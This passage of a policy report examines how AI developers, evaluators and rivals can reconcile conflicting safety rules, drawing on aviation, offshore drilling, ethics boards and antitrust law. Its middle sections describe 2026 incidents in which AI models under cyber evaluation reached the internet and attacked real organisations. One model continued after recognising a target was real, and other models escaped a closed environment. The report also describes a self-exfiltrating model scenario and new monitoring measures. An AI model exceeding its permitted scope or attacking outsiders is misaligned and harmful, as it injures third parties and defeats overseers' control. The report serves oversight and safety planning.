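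The manuals were only one of several causes. The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had also switched off part of his equipment, including the visual alert that would have shown him the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. A clear precedence rule wouldn't have fixed these problems, but it could have let the Tupolev's crew know which instruction to follow in the last 36 seconds.

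In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS orders even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO has since adopted such a rule. Choosing TCAS was sensible because it coordinates both aircraft, while the controller's radar picture was up to 12 seconds old. The BFU also recommended developing equipment that would automatically show controllers any TCAS order.

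Two AI companies can apply the same reasoning to a test they both supervise. They could agree that an automatic monitor's order to end a run takes precedence over a project manager's instruction to finish it, because the monitor works from current data and the manager may be reading an hourly summary. Both companies would have to put the same wording in every manual their staff use. Staff should also practise following the monitor's orders, since neither of the Tupolev's pilots had ever responded to a real TCAS order or trained for one in a simulator.

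Pilots on a collision course need one answer that works without discussion, but companies that disagree about a release date have days to consider the details. The companies should let one policy automatically take precedence only when a decision can't wait, and let named people decide the rest.

### What a bridging document has to settle

A bridging document is a written agreement on how two organisations' safety rules fit together on shared work. It should include the precedence rule and let staff know who will carry it out. It must settle at least four points.

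First, the document should name who may stop the work. Otherwise, a worried employee may spend crucial minutes looking for someone with authority. Each company should be able to stop the work alone, but the document should require both to agree before they restart it.

It should also list which party's limits apply to each activity. "The stricter rule applies" is too vague if the two policies have different triggers, or if each requires an act the other forbids. For a model test, the list would cover network access, permitted targets, filters against misuse, and the storage of results.

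Someone has to monitor whether staff and models stay within each limit. The company that sets a limit may be unable to see the machines where the model runs, so the document should state who monitors them, how often, and whether they do so live or afterwards.

Finally, the document should list who must hear about a problem and how quickly. The list should include the partner, any outsiders the problem has harmed, and other customers who may face the same fault.

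### The bridging document at Macondo

A company can sign such a document and still leave the main danger out of it. On 20 April 2010, the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, releasing oil and gas uncontrollably. The explosion and fire on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people and injured 17. BP was in charge of the well, and Transocean supplied and operated the rig.

BP and Transocean each had their own safety management system, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). They agreed that Transocean's would govern drilling on the rig, with additions from BP in a bridging document. In effect, they followed the rules of the company running the rig. A Transocean safety manager later explained in testimony that "we can't run both systems onboard one vessel".

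Senior managers from both companies signed the five-page bridging document. Its central table covered fall protection, protective equipment, travel, general safe work practices, incident reporting and diving. Five of the six topics concerned injuries to individual workers. Incident reporting could also have covered larger accidents, but the document had no separate provisions for preventing a major accident such as a blowout.

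The companies' process for improving the document was weak. They promised to form a joint team that would meet every quarter to close gaps between their systems, but they set no date for forming it and no goals for reviewing the safety of well operations. They had revised the document four times, to address topics such as scaffolding and electrical safety or to change administrative details.

BP and Transocean both had rules about major accidents, and both required staff to reduce risks as far as was reasonably practicable. In May 2008, a presentation to BP's drilling managers proposed a table showing which barriers against a blowout were BP's responsibility and which were its contractors'. BP never used it. In September 2009, BP added requirements for identifying major hazards to its contract with Transocean, but they weren't due to apply until September 2010, five months after the Deepwater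 Horizon blowout.

BP also had a late warning in February 2010, when a team it had asked to review the bridging documents on contractors' rigs found most of them outdated or poorly understood. North Sea regulators audited 11 rigs in 2012 and 2013 and found similar problems. The documents didn't make roles clear, and the people they affected most hadn't checked them well enough.

A better document might not have prevented the blowout, since BP already had stronger rules that it didn't apply at the well. But if the companies had filled in the table from 2008, they would have had to notice any barrier that no one was responsible for. Two AI companies can do the same check before they sign an agreement, by writing down the worst accident their joint work could cause and looking for the clause that makes someone responsible for preventing it.

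### The incidents at Irregular

When companies test a model's hacking skills, the worst accident is an attack on someone outside the test. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed such attacks, and more than one involved the same outside evaluator, Irregular, a startup with offices in Israel and the US.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet from or through Irregular's test environment and broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network.

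Responsibility for the limits was split between the two companies.

| Limit | Who set it | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network access | Irregular, in its test environment | The internet was open |
| Instructions to the model | Anthropic | They described the environment as offline but set no boundaries on where to search |
| Choice of target | Irregular | In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website |
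| Filters against misuse | Anthropic | It had deliberately left them off to measure the model's full ability |
| Review of test records | Both | Neither company noticed the open connection until late July, though the first incidents date from April |

Anthropic attributes the open connection both to a "misunderstanding" between the companies and to a misconfiguration that neither knew about. A misunderstanding suggests that they had different ideas about whether the test should be offline, which a clear bridging document could have corrected. If both believed the test was offline and the machines were set up wrongly, the companies had no policy conflict to settle and instead needed someone to check the connection before each test. The second explanation seems more likely because Anthropic describes the misconfiguration more specifically, though both may be partly true.

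Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at first hadn't noticed anything. Irregular didn't know about its fault until Anthropic told it, so it had no reason to warn other customers before then. A bridging document could have required a call on the first day.

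Meta disclosed a similar case in August. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta said its model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service, much as other companies' models had. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* reports that Meta attributed the unintended internet access to a configuration error by the testing firm. A spokesperson for Irregular told Reuters that it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and that no issues remained open.

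Meta and Irregular therefore agree that the fault lay in the test environment. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", while acknowledging that both companies could have caught the problem. Anthropic's approach is a better starting point for a developer, because the organisations its model attacks have no contract with the evaluator and never agreed to the test.

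Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI's models were among those that compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) includes them. The Record treats the attack on Hugging Face as a separate case, in which the models escaped from a closed environment. The difference affects the remedy, because checking that a connection is closed doesn't protect against a model that can open it.

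### What Anthropic now asks of its evaluators

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents and later resumed them under new conditions. It set out these conditions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after the first disclosure. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these conditions, and it follows them itself.

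The new practices make it much clearer whose limits apply. By default, an evaluator must run cyber tests in an environment with no outside connection except to the model, and must verify this before every evaluation. Before starting, the evaluator should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close supervision and without internet access. The evaluator should confirm that the task is solvable, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.

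Each prompt must now list the permitted targets and actions, and phrase the boundaries as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" is still a clear rule, but "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead a model to mistake a real company for part of the exercise.

Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test records, after the tests were over. Evaluators should now monitor the model continuously, and if it goes beyond its permitted scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. This gives the automatic stop the kind of precedence that pilots now give to TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system.

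Some tests need internet access, so a closed environment can't protect outsiders during them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. For such tests of unreleased models, Anthropic plans to work with the evaluator to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its scope. Anthropic doesn't specify who decides if the two disagree about this.

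Anthropic also changed its view of its own part in the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. By the end of August it also blamed the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, and their tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. One older model had continued its attack after recognising that a system was real, while the newest stopped on its own. An evaluator can close a network connection, but only the developer can train a model to stop, so a contract that blames only the evaluator would leave out the developer's part of the remedy.

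The published practices are weakest on notification. They require an alert to reach a person, but set no deadline for telling Anthropic, the evaluator's other customers, or an organisation that the model has attacked. Without a deadline, the next fault in a shared test environment could again go unreported for days.

Irregular works for several developers, so it may soon have several sets of practices to follow. It can meet most technical requirements by adopting the strictest version of each. Reporting is harder, because one developer may require Irregular to warn it immediately about any fault in the test environment, while another's confidentiality terms may forbid Irregular from discussing its tests with anyone. The developers could avoid this conflict by adding a clause that lets an evaluator report a fault in its own environment without naming the customer or the model.

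## Settling it by agreement between the parties

A bridging document gives staff instructions to follow while two companies disagree, but it does not resolve the disagreement. To do that, one company can rely on the other's review, each can recognise the other's rules as equivalent, or both can adopt a common rule.

### Reliance, recognition and a common rule

Under a reliance agreement, one party accepts the other's review in place of its own. In the search-engine example, the distributor would wait for the decision of the developer's safety board and accept it. The agreement has to name the model version and the planned use that the board will review, and it should entitle the distributor to the full report. It should also require the developer to announce later changes to the model, and let the distributor withdraw if it stops trusting the reviews.

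Relying on the other party's review tends to fail because the review covered a different use of the model. The developer may have tested the model as a stand-alone chatbot, while the distributor connects it to live search results. The first sign is that the product described in the report doesn't match the one about to launch.

Under mutual recognition, each company keeps its own rules and accepts compliance with the other's as good enough. Microsoft and OpenAI could do this for the biological danger that Microsoft calls "Critical" and OpenAI calls "High". They would need a table of equivalent clauses that gives the version of each policy, a list of clauses with no equivalent, and a promise to notify each other before changing any clause in the table.

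Such a table goes out of date quickly because developers often revise their policies. The parties should worry if one of them publishes a new version and nobody checks the table against it.

A common rule replaces both companies' rules on one point. The parties have to agree on its wording, the test, who interprets it, and how to change it. They may still read the same words differently, which they can check early by giving both safety teams the same few past cases and comparing the answers.

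Reliance makes most sense when one party knows much more about the model, and recognition when both have competent reviewers and similar standards. A common rule takes the most negotiation, so it is worthwhile mainly for questions that come up with every release.

### One research plan and 43 ethics boards

The best measurements of how bodies with equal authority judge the same thing come from research ethics boards. In the United States, most research on people needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that usually belongs to the hospital or university doing the research. No board can overrule another, and when a study involved many hospitals, each hospital's board traditionally reviewed the same plan.

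*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes what happened when the researchers sent one plan for an observational study to 43 sites of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, in which one or a few experienced members decide for the whole review board.

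| Decision | Sites |
| --- | --- |
| Exempted the study from review | 1 |
| Gave it an expedited review | 10 |
| Required a review by the full board | 31 |
| Rejected it as too risky | 1 |

Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process over 19 months, or roughly 109 hours per site. Although 76% of sites sent the application back at least once, only 12% asked for any change to the procedure or substance of the study. Most other changes were to the wording of the consent form.

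The additional scrutiny didn't reliably make the study safer. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

The authors were also the applicants, so they saw the process as people waiting for the boards' decisions. Federal rules allow an expedited review but don't require one, so the 31 boards that chose a full review broke no rule. But the board that exempted the study and the board that rejected it can't both have been right. All 43 sites belonged to one government department and worked under the same federal regulations. Two AI companies that adopt identical wording should therefore not assume they will make identical decisions.

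### One board for many hospitals

Hospitals can avoid these differences by relying on a single board of record, whose decision applies at every site. In 2001, the US National Cancer Institute set up a central board for its large cancer trials. *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board* (Wagner, Murray and colleagues, 2010) compared hospitals that used the central board with hospitals that used their own.

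Reviews were about 34 days faster on average at hospitals affiliated with the central board, and research staff spent about six fewer hours on each. Each initial review cost $717 less. But the central board cost $161,000 a month to run, about $55,000 more than it saved. The authors thought that hospitals would have saved more if they had used the central board as intended.

The comparison relied on surveys, and hospitals that joined may have differed from those that didn't. It also didn't measure whether the central board made better decisions, because nobody had a standard definition of a good review. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office was still recommending that federal agencies examine how to measure the boards' effectiveness.

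The government made single review compulsory anyway. The National Institutes of Health has required it since January 2018 for most studies it funds that follow one plan at several US sites. A wider federal rule has applied since January 2020. A standard agreement called SMART IRB saves hospitals from negotiating a contract for each study. An institution signs it once and then decides, study by study, whether to rely on another board. The relying hospital remains responsible for local matters such as training its researchers.

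Single review has therefore probably saved time, but there is little evidence that it protects participants better. It removes disagreement whether or not the chosen board is right, and a mistake by that board affects every site. Two AI companies could limit this danger if the company relying on the review checked a few randomly chosen cases itself. Unlike the hospitals, they would have to agree on a reviewer without pressure from a common funder.

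### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

AI developers have published one attempt to review each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both published their results in August, Anthropic under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

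Each company agreed to relax some safeguards outside its models that would have interfered with the tests. This was something like a waiver, limited to one tester and one purpose. The models kept the behaviour they had learned in training, including refusing some requests.

Anthropic found that o3 looked at least as well aligned as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions when some conflicted, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety training.

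In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and also got more wrong. These results don't show which behaviour is safer, so the companies could agree on them and still want different rules. A doctor checking a dose may prefer no answer to a wrong one, while someone drafting a quiz may accept some wrong answers to get more questions answered.

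The exercise couldn't have delayed a launch either. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the companies tested only models already available to the public. Both had released newer models by the time they published their results. They hadn't agreed on a score that would count as a failure, and their results weren't directly comparable because each company used its own tests. The tests also couldn't show how well the relaxed safeguards worked.

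A more useful exercise would cover an unreleased model, and the parties would agree in advance on what score counts as failing and what happens if the model fails. That would turn an exchange of information into a reliance agreement. It would also give a rival an early look at a commercial product, which would raise serious competition law concerns.

### What rivals tell each other now

No second published exchange of this kind is known. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. His statement confirms that the three companies were in contact, but not that they tested each other's models. A commentary from July, aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, describes joint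 evaluations among the three as an established practice, but too generally to confirm a new exercise.

The companies have a more permanent channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the Forum announced an agreement that lets its members share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities in advanced AI models.

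Sharing is voluntary, and Felstead found very few public details about how it works. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often members use the agreement, or whether anyone used it to warn the others about the faulty test environment at Irregular. The agreement may help members notice the same danger at the same time, but each member still decides on its own how to respond.

### Agreements to pause

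Rivals could also agree on what they will do after a warning. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes such a scheme. A developer or an auditor tests an advanced model for dangerous capabilities. If the model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models. Other developers are told about the failure and pause work on their own similar models. The developer that found the danger then investigates it and adds safeguards, and work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

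Besides pausing new training, developers would restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research, so that outsiders couldn't copy the dangerous capability. They therefore couldn't publish the weights of their most advanced models.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
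| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, with penalties in the contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests all their models | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

"Coordinated Pausing" considers voluntary pausing the easiest option to arrange and the least desirable. A contract between developers is stronger, and the paper's version would name an independent arbitrator for disputes. But courts in many countries rarely force a company to keep such a promise, so a developer could continue its work and pay the penalty. The paper finds a mutual auditor especially promising because every developer would face the same tests and thresholds. However, companies would have to let one organisation make decisions that could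 cost them billions of dollars.

In a variation of the scheme with several auditors, a developer that has fallen behind might also try to trigger a pause so that it can catch up. A high threshold would make this harder but would let more dangerous models through. Alaga and Schuett don't set the threshold or define a "similar" model. Developers' policies already differ on these details, so developers would have to settle much of the original conflict before they could use a pausing agreement.

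In 2026, OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models and Anthropic delayed its next training run, but neither had promised to stop if the other did. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress consider making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. He argued that only a law could make every company comply.

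### A registry of plans

Developers that won't promise to act together could at least tell each other what they would do, through the public registry that Mengesha proposes. Each "if-then" plan would name its trigger, the action to be taken, and the money or staff set aside for it. An independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios. The authority could publish the scenarios but show the plans only to the organisations concerned.

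One of Mengesha's scenarios is a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but can't improve itself further. Suppose the developer files a plan to shut down every machine where the model might be running, while its cloud provider files a plan to keep those machines running so that investigators can trace the copies. Each plan makes sense alone, but the companies can't carry out both. With the registry, a reviewer would tell them about the conflict, possibly months before an incident.

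To discourage empty promises, the government could reward good plans with access to public computing power or eligibility for public contracts. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act. The bond, like a fine for lax safeguards, would have to be larger if the authority might not notice the failure.

The registry commits companies to less than a pausing agreement does, since each company writes its own plan and can change it. For the same reason, the registry can reveal a conflict without settling it. The companies would still need to choose between the two plans for the machines, perhaps with a precedence rule.

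### Which agreements competition law puts at risk

Competition law matters most when the parties are rivals. Two teams in one company normally count as a single party under US competition law, so they can't form an illegal agreement with each other. A developer and its distributor have more reason to be careful if they also compete, as OpenAI and Microsoft do.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output are usually illegal *per se*, meaning that courts don't consider their actual effects or any justification for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue.

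| Agreement between rival developers | Likely position in US law |
| --- | --- |
| Test each other's released models | Probably lawful |
| Share incident reports, vulnerabilities and defences | Probably lawful |
| Adopt minimum safeguards that anyone may exceed | Probably lawful if the process is open and the safeguards don't serve to exclude competitors |
| Exchange release dates or pricing plans | Risky |
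| Pause training or release together | Very risky without a law that requires it |
| Promise not to exceed the minimum safeguards | Very risky |
| Set a common price to pay for safety work | Illegal *per se* |

Felstead sees little antitrust risk in voluntary pausing, because a company that stops on its own has made no agreement. An agreement between developers to pause carries a "considerable risk", since they would be promising each other to produce less. If a law required the pause, complying with it would not break antitrust law.

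The legality of a mutual auditor is harder to judge. Alaga and Schuett imagined that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, though they stressed that they weren't antitrust experts. Felstead is less confident, because one developer's failed test would still stop another's work even if the developers never signed a contract with each other. A court might apply the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and its tests were objective.

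A good motive isn't a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an argument by the National Society of Professional Engineers that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Developers who say that less competition will make AI safer are making a similar argument.

Some lawyers think AI developers can make a better legal case for safety agreements. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and count as lawful side conditions of a legitimate collaboration, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers have harmed their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated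 any delay as a consequence.

Bergmayer's point should affect the terms of the agreement as well as how the parties describe it. An agreement that "neither of us will release before March" limits output directly. An agreement that "each of us will run these tests before a release" lets the faster company release first and gives both a reason to improve their testing. The second agreement is easier to defend, and probably better for safety, because it depends on the state of the model instead of the date.

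An agreement can also be illegal because it limits safety. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Two developers that adopt a common minimum standard should therefore state in it that either may be stricter. A company that wants its partner to relax a stricter rule should be especially careful if the partner is also a rival.

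Sharing safety information can also reveal a company's commercial plans to a rival. A message with technical details of an attack on a model helps other developers defend theirs, but it might also disclose a launch date. A company that tests a rival's unreleased model could work out what the rival is about to sell. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recommends defining a collaboration narrowly, limiting exchanges of sensitive information, and leaving each company to make its own decisions. For example, a company could send its test results only to the other's safety staff, and not to the people who set prices and release dates.

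### What guidance exists

Companies have had less guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for agreements the agencies would normally not challenge. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and another covered joint research if at least three independent groups were doing comparable work. Felstead doubts that these zones would have helped the leading AI developers much.

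They began asking for comments on a replacement in February 2026. In its notice, the FTC asks, among other things, which new technologies and forms of information sharing need more guidance. The comment period closed in May, and no replacement is known to have followed. The Justice Department did issue a memo on AI on 3 December, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as a reminder of companies' duties under existing law when they use AI.

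The closest guidance is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. By analogy, AI developers can probably warn each other about ways to bypass a model's safeguards. The statement gives much less support to an agreement on how fast to develop new models. According to Perfil, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September 2026 that the government was considering an update to cover AI.

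Congress has also passed two laws that could help or serve as models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge contracts on joint research and testing under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. But the law doesn't protect agreements that restrict the sale of products, so Felstead thinks it may not cover a pause. He suggests a narrow amendment for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

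The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted exchanges about cyber threats from antitrust law. Congress gave the law an expiry date, so companies should check that it is still in force before relying on it. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information about risks from advanced AI models.

A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department would probably respond. Neither a letter nor new guidelines would bind a private plaintiff, though courts may find them persuasive, according to Mondaq.

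### A real risk or an excuse?

The developers disagree about whether antitrust law prevents them from cooperating on safety. In September 2026, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). His position is more plausible for an exchange of test results than for a joint pause.

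Officials of both political parties have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules behind a waiver. Their worry is reasonable, because a shared safeguard that costs $50 million a year would burden Cohere far more than OpenAI.

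Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One cited a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so they aren't a representative sample of the profession.

Companies also risk lawsuits from private plaintiffs. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so made the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint relies largely on public statements of 12 September in which the companies' leaders responded favourably to Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs don't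 object to a company slowing down on its own.

The case looks weak if those statements are the main evidence, because the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and rivals can hold the same opinion without agreeing to anything. But even a weak case costs money to defend, and a signed agreement to pause would give future plaintiffs the evidence that the current ones may lack.

The antitrust risk is therefore real for joint pauses, but it is mostly an excuse for refusing to share incident reports or test results. When Woodward offered to meet any developer with a concern, he said that none had asked. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption, but a broad one that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A company that says antitrust law prevents a modest exchange of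 safety information can test that claim by describing the exchange in a few pages and asking for a business review letter. If it hasn't asked, its partners have little reason to accept that explanation.

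## Settling it through an industry body, an expert panel or an auditor

When two companies can't agree on a rule, an industry body can write one for both of them, an expert panel can decide a disputed fact, and an auditor can check whether each company keeps its promises. None of these has power over a company that hasn't accepted it, unless a law requires the company to accept it.

### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

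The best-known plan for an industry body comes from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he called for a US body to test the most capable models before their release. He wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, was probably only a few years away.

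His plan has two stages, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). At first, developers would voluntarily share new models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in biology and cyber attacks. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before developers could deploy them in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

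Independent experts would hold most of the board's seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire first-rate specialists and run large tests (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

In the first stage, the body would design tests and find facts. A developer that refused to take part would lose only the prestige that Hassabis expects tested models to have. In the second stage, a developer that refused couldn't sell its model in the US. The body couldn't move to the second stage on its own, because only a government can ban sales.

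The first stage might also be poor preparation for the second. Developers who volunteer probably expect to pass. If they submit ten models and all ten pass, the tests may be too easy, or the developers of the dangerous models may have stayed away. The body could check whether the tests are too easy by including a few models in which a developer has deliberately left a dangerous ability, and counting how many its staff catch.

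Hassabis was partly reacting to events in June, when the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks to get them released, with no established procedure. To avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI agreed to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had vetted. The government had the authority to decide in both cases, but the developers couldn't know in advance what it would accept.

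Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed the proposal within a week, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The heads of the laboratories agreed that someone should test their models but disagreed about who should make the final decision.

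### What the companies have confirmed

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. Most other details come from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarises that article and follow-up reports, and adds that her outlet hadn't verified the article's claims.

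| Claim | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| The three companies are working on a standards body modelled on a US financial regulator | OpenAI |
| They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Unnamed sources |
| They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 | Unnamed sources |
| It would have no government oversight | Unnamed sources |
| It would set standards for tests before release, for reporting incidents and for certifying outside auditors | Later press reports |
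| It could punish a company that breaks its standards | Nobody has set out its enforcement powers |

Archyde, a news aggregator, claimed that the authority launched in early October, but no other source is known to have confirmed this.

The lack of government oversight is the largest departure from Hassabis's proposal. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, the White House was reviewing a plan of the same kind in July, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Information reported that the laboratories had wanted federal oversight too, but their plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Without the government, the authority can't reach the second stage, in which passing the tests becomes compulsory.

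The reports name three developers and no distributor. Nadella liked the idea, but nothing suggests that Microsoft has joined. If a developer belongs to the authority and its distributor doesn't, a rule about testing new models on the public binds only the developer. The two companies in the search-engine example would still have no rule that binds them both, though the developer could now cite a standard that several companies share.

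### How the plan compares with FINRA

Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-funded body that writes and applies rules for its own members. It regulates American brokers, monitors trading for manipulation, licenses professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a private nonprofit supervised by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

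| | FINRA | The planned AI authority, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes rules | Yes, but most need the SEC's approval | Yes, on tests, incidents and auditors |
| Interprets them | Yes, in disciplinary cases | Not reported |
| Finds facts | Inspects firms and monitors trading | Probably through tests and certified auditors |
| Enforces them | Can fine, suspend or expel a firm | Not set out |
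| Who pays | Members, through fees | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal |
| Who may refuse | Almost no broker that deals with the public | Apparently any company |
| Who stands above it | The SEC, then the federal courts | Nobody |

American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to give up that business. A developer expelled from a voluntary authority could keep selling its model to the same customers.

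FINRA also generally requires member firms to take their business disputes with each other to its arbitrators. Neither firm has to persuade the other to accept an arbiter after a dispute starts, because both accepted one when they joined. Two AI companies in a dispute usually have no such agreement. The AI authority could adopt the same rule without government help, since members could agree to it by contract. This would probably help two companies with conflicting policies more than another set of recommended tests would.

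The SEC's supervision protects firms that FINRA treats unfairly. A small broker that thinks a rule favours its large competitors can object before the SEC approves it, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. Under the reported plan, a small AI developer could appeal only to the body that its competitors founded.

A voluntary authority could still gain some power to enforce its decisions through its members' customers. Microsoft kept Grok 4 in a private preview because of its own tests, and a distributor could likewise refuse any model without the authority's certificate. The lost sales would penalize a developer like the fine in the prisoner's dilemma. Each distributor would need to decide alone, because an agreement among distributors to refuse uncertified developers could break competition law.

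### The panel that was to verify AGI

Expert panels suit disputes whose outcome depends on one fact. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Until then, the decision had belonged to OpenAI's board.

Large sums depended on when the panel confirmed AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until then, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the confirmation or 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would therefore profit from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so neither could credibly decide alone.

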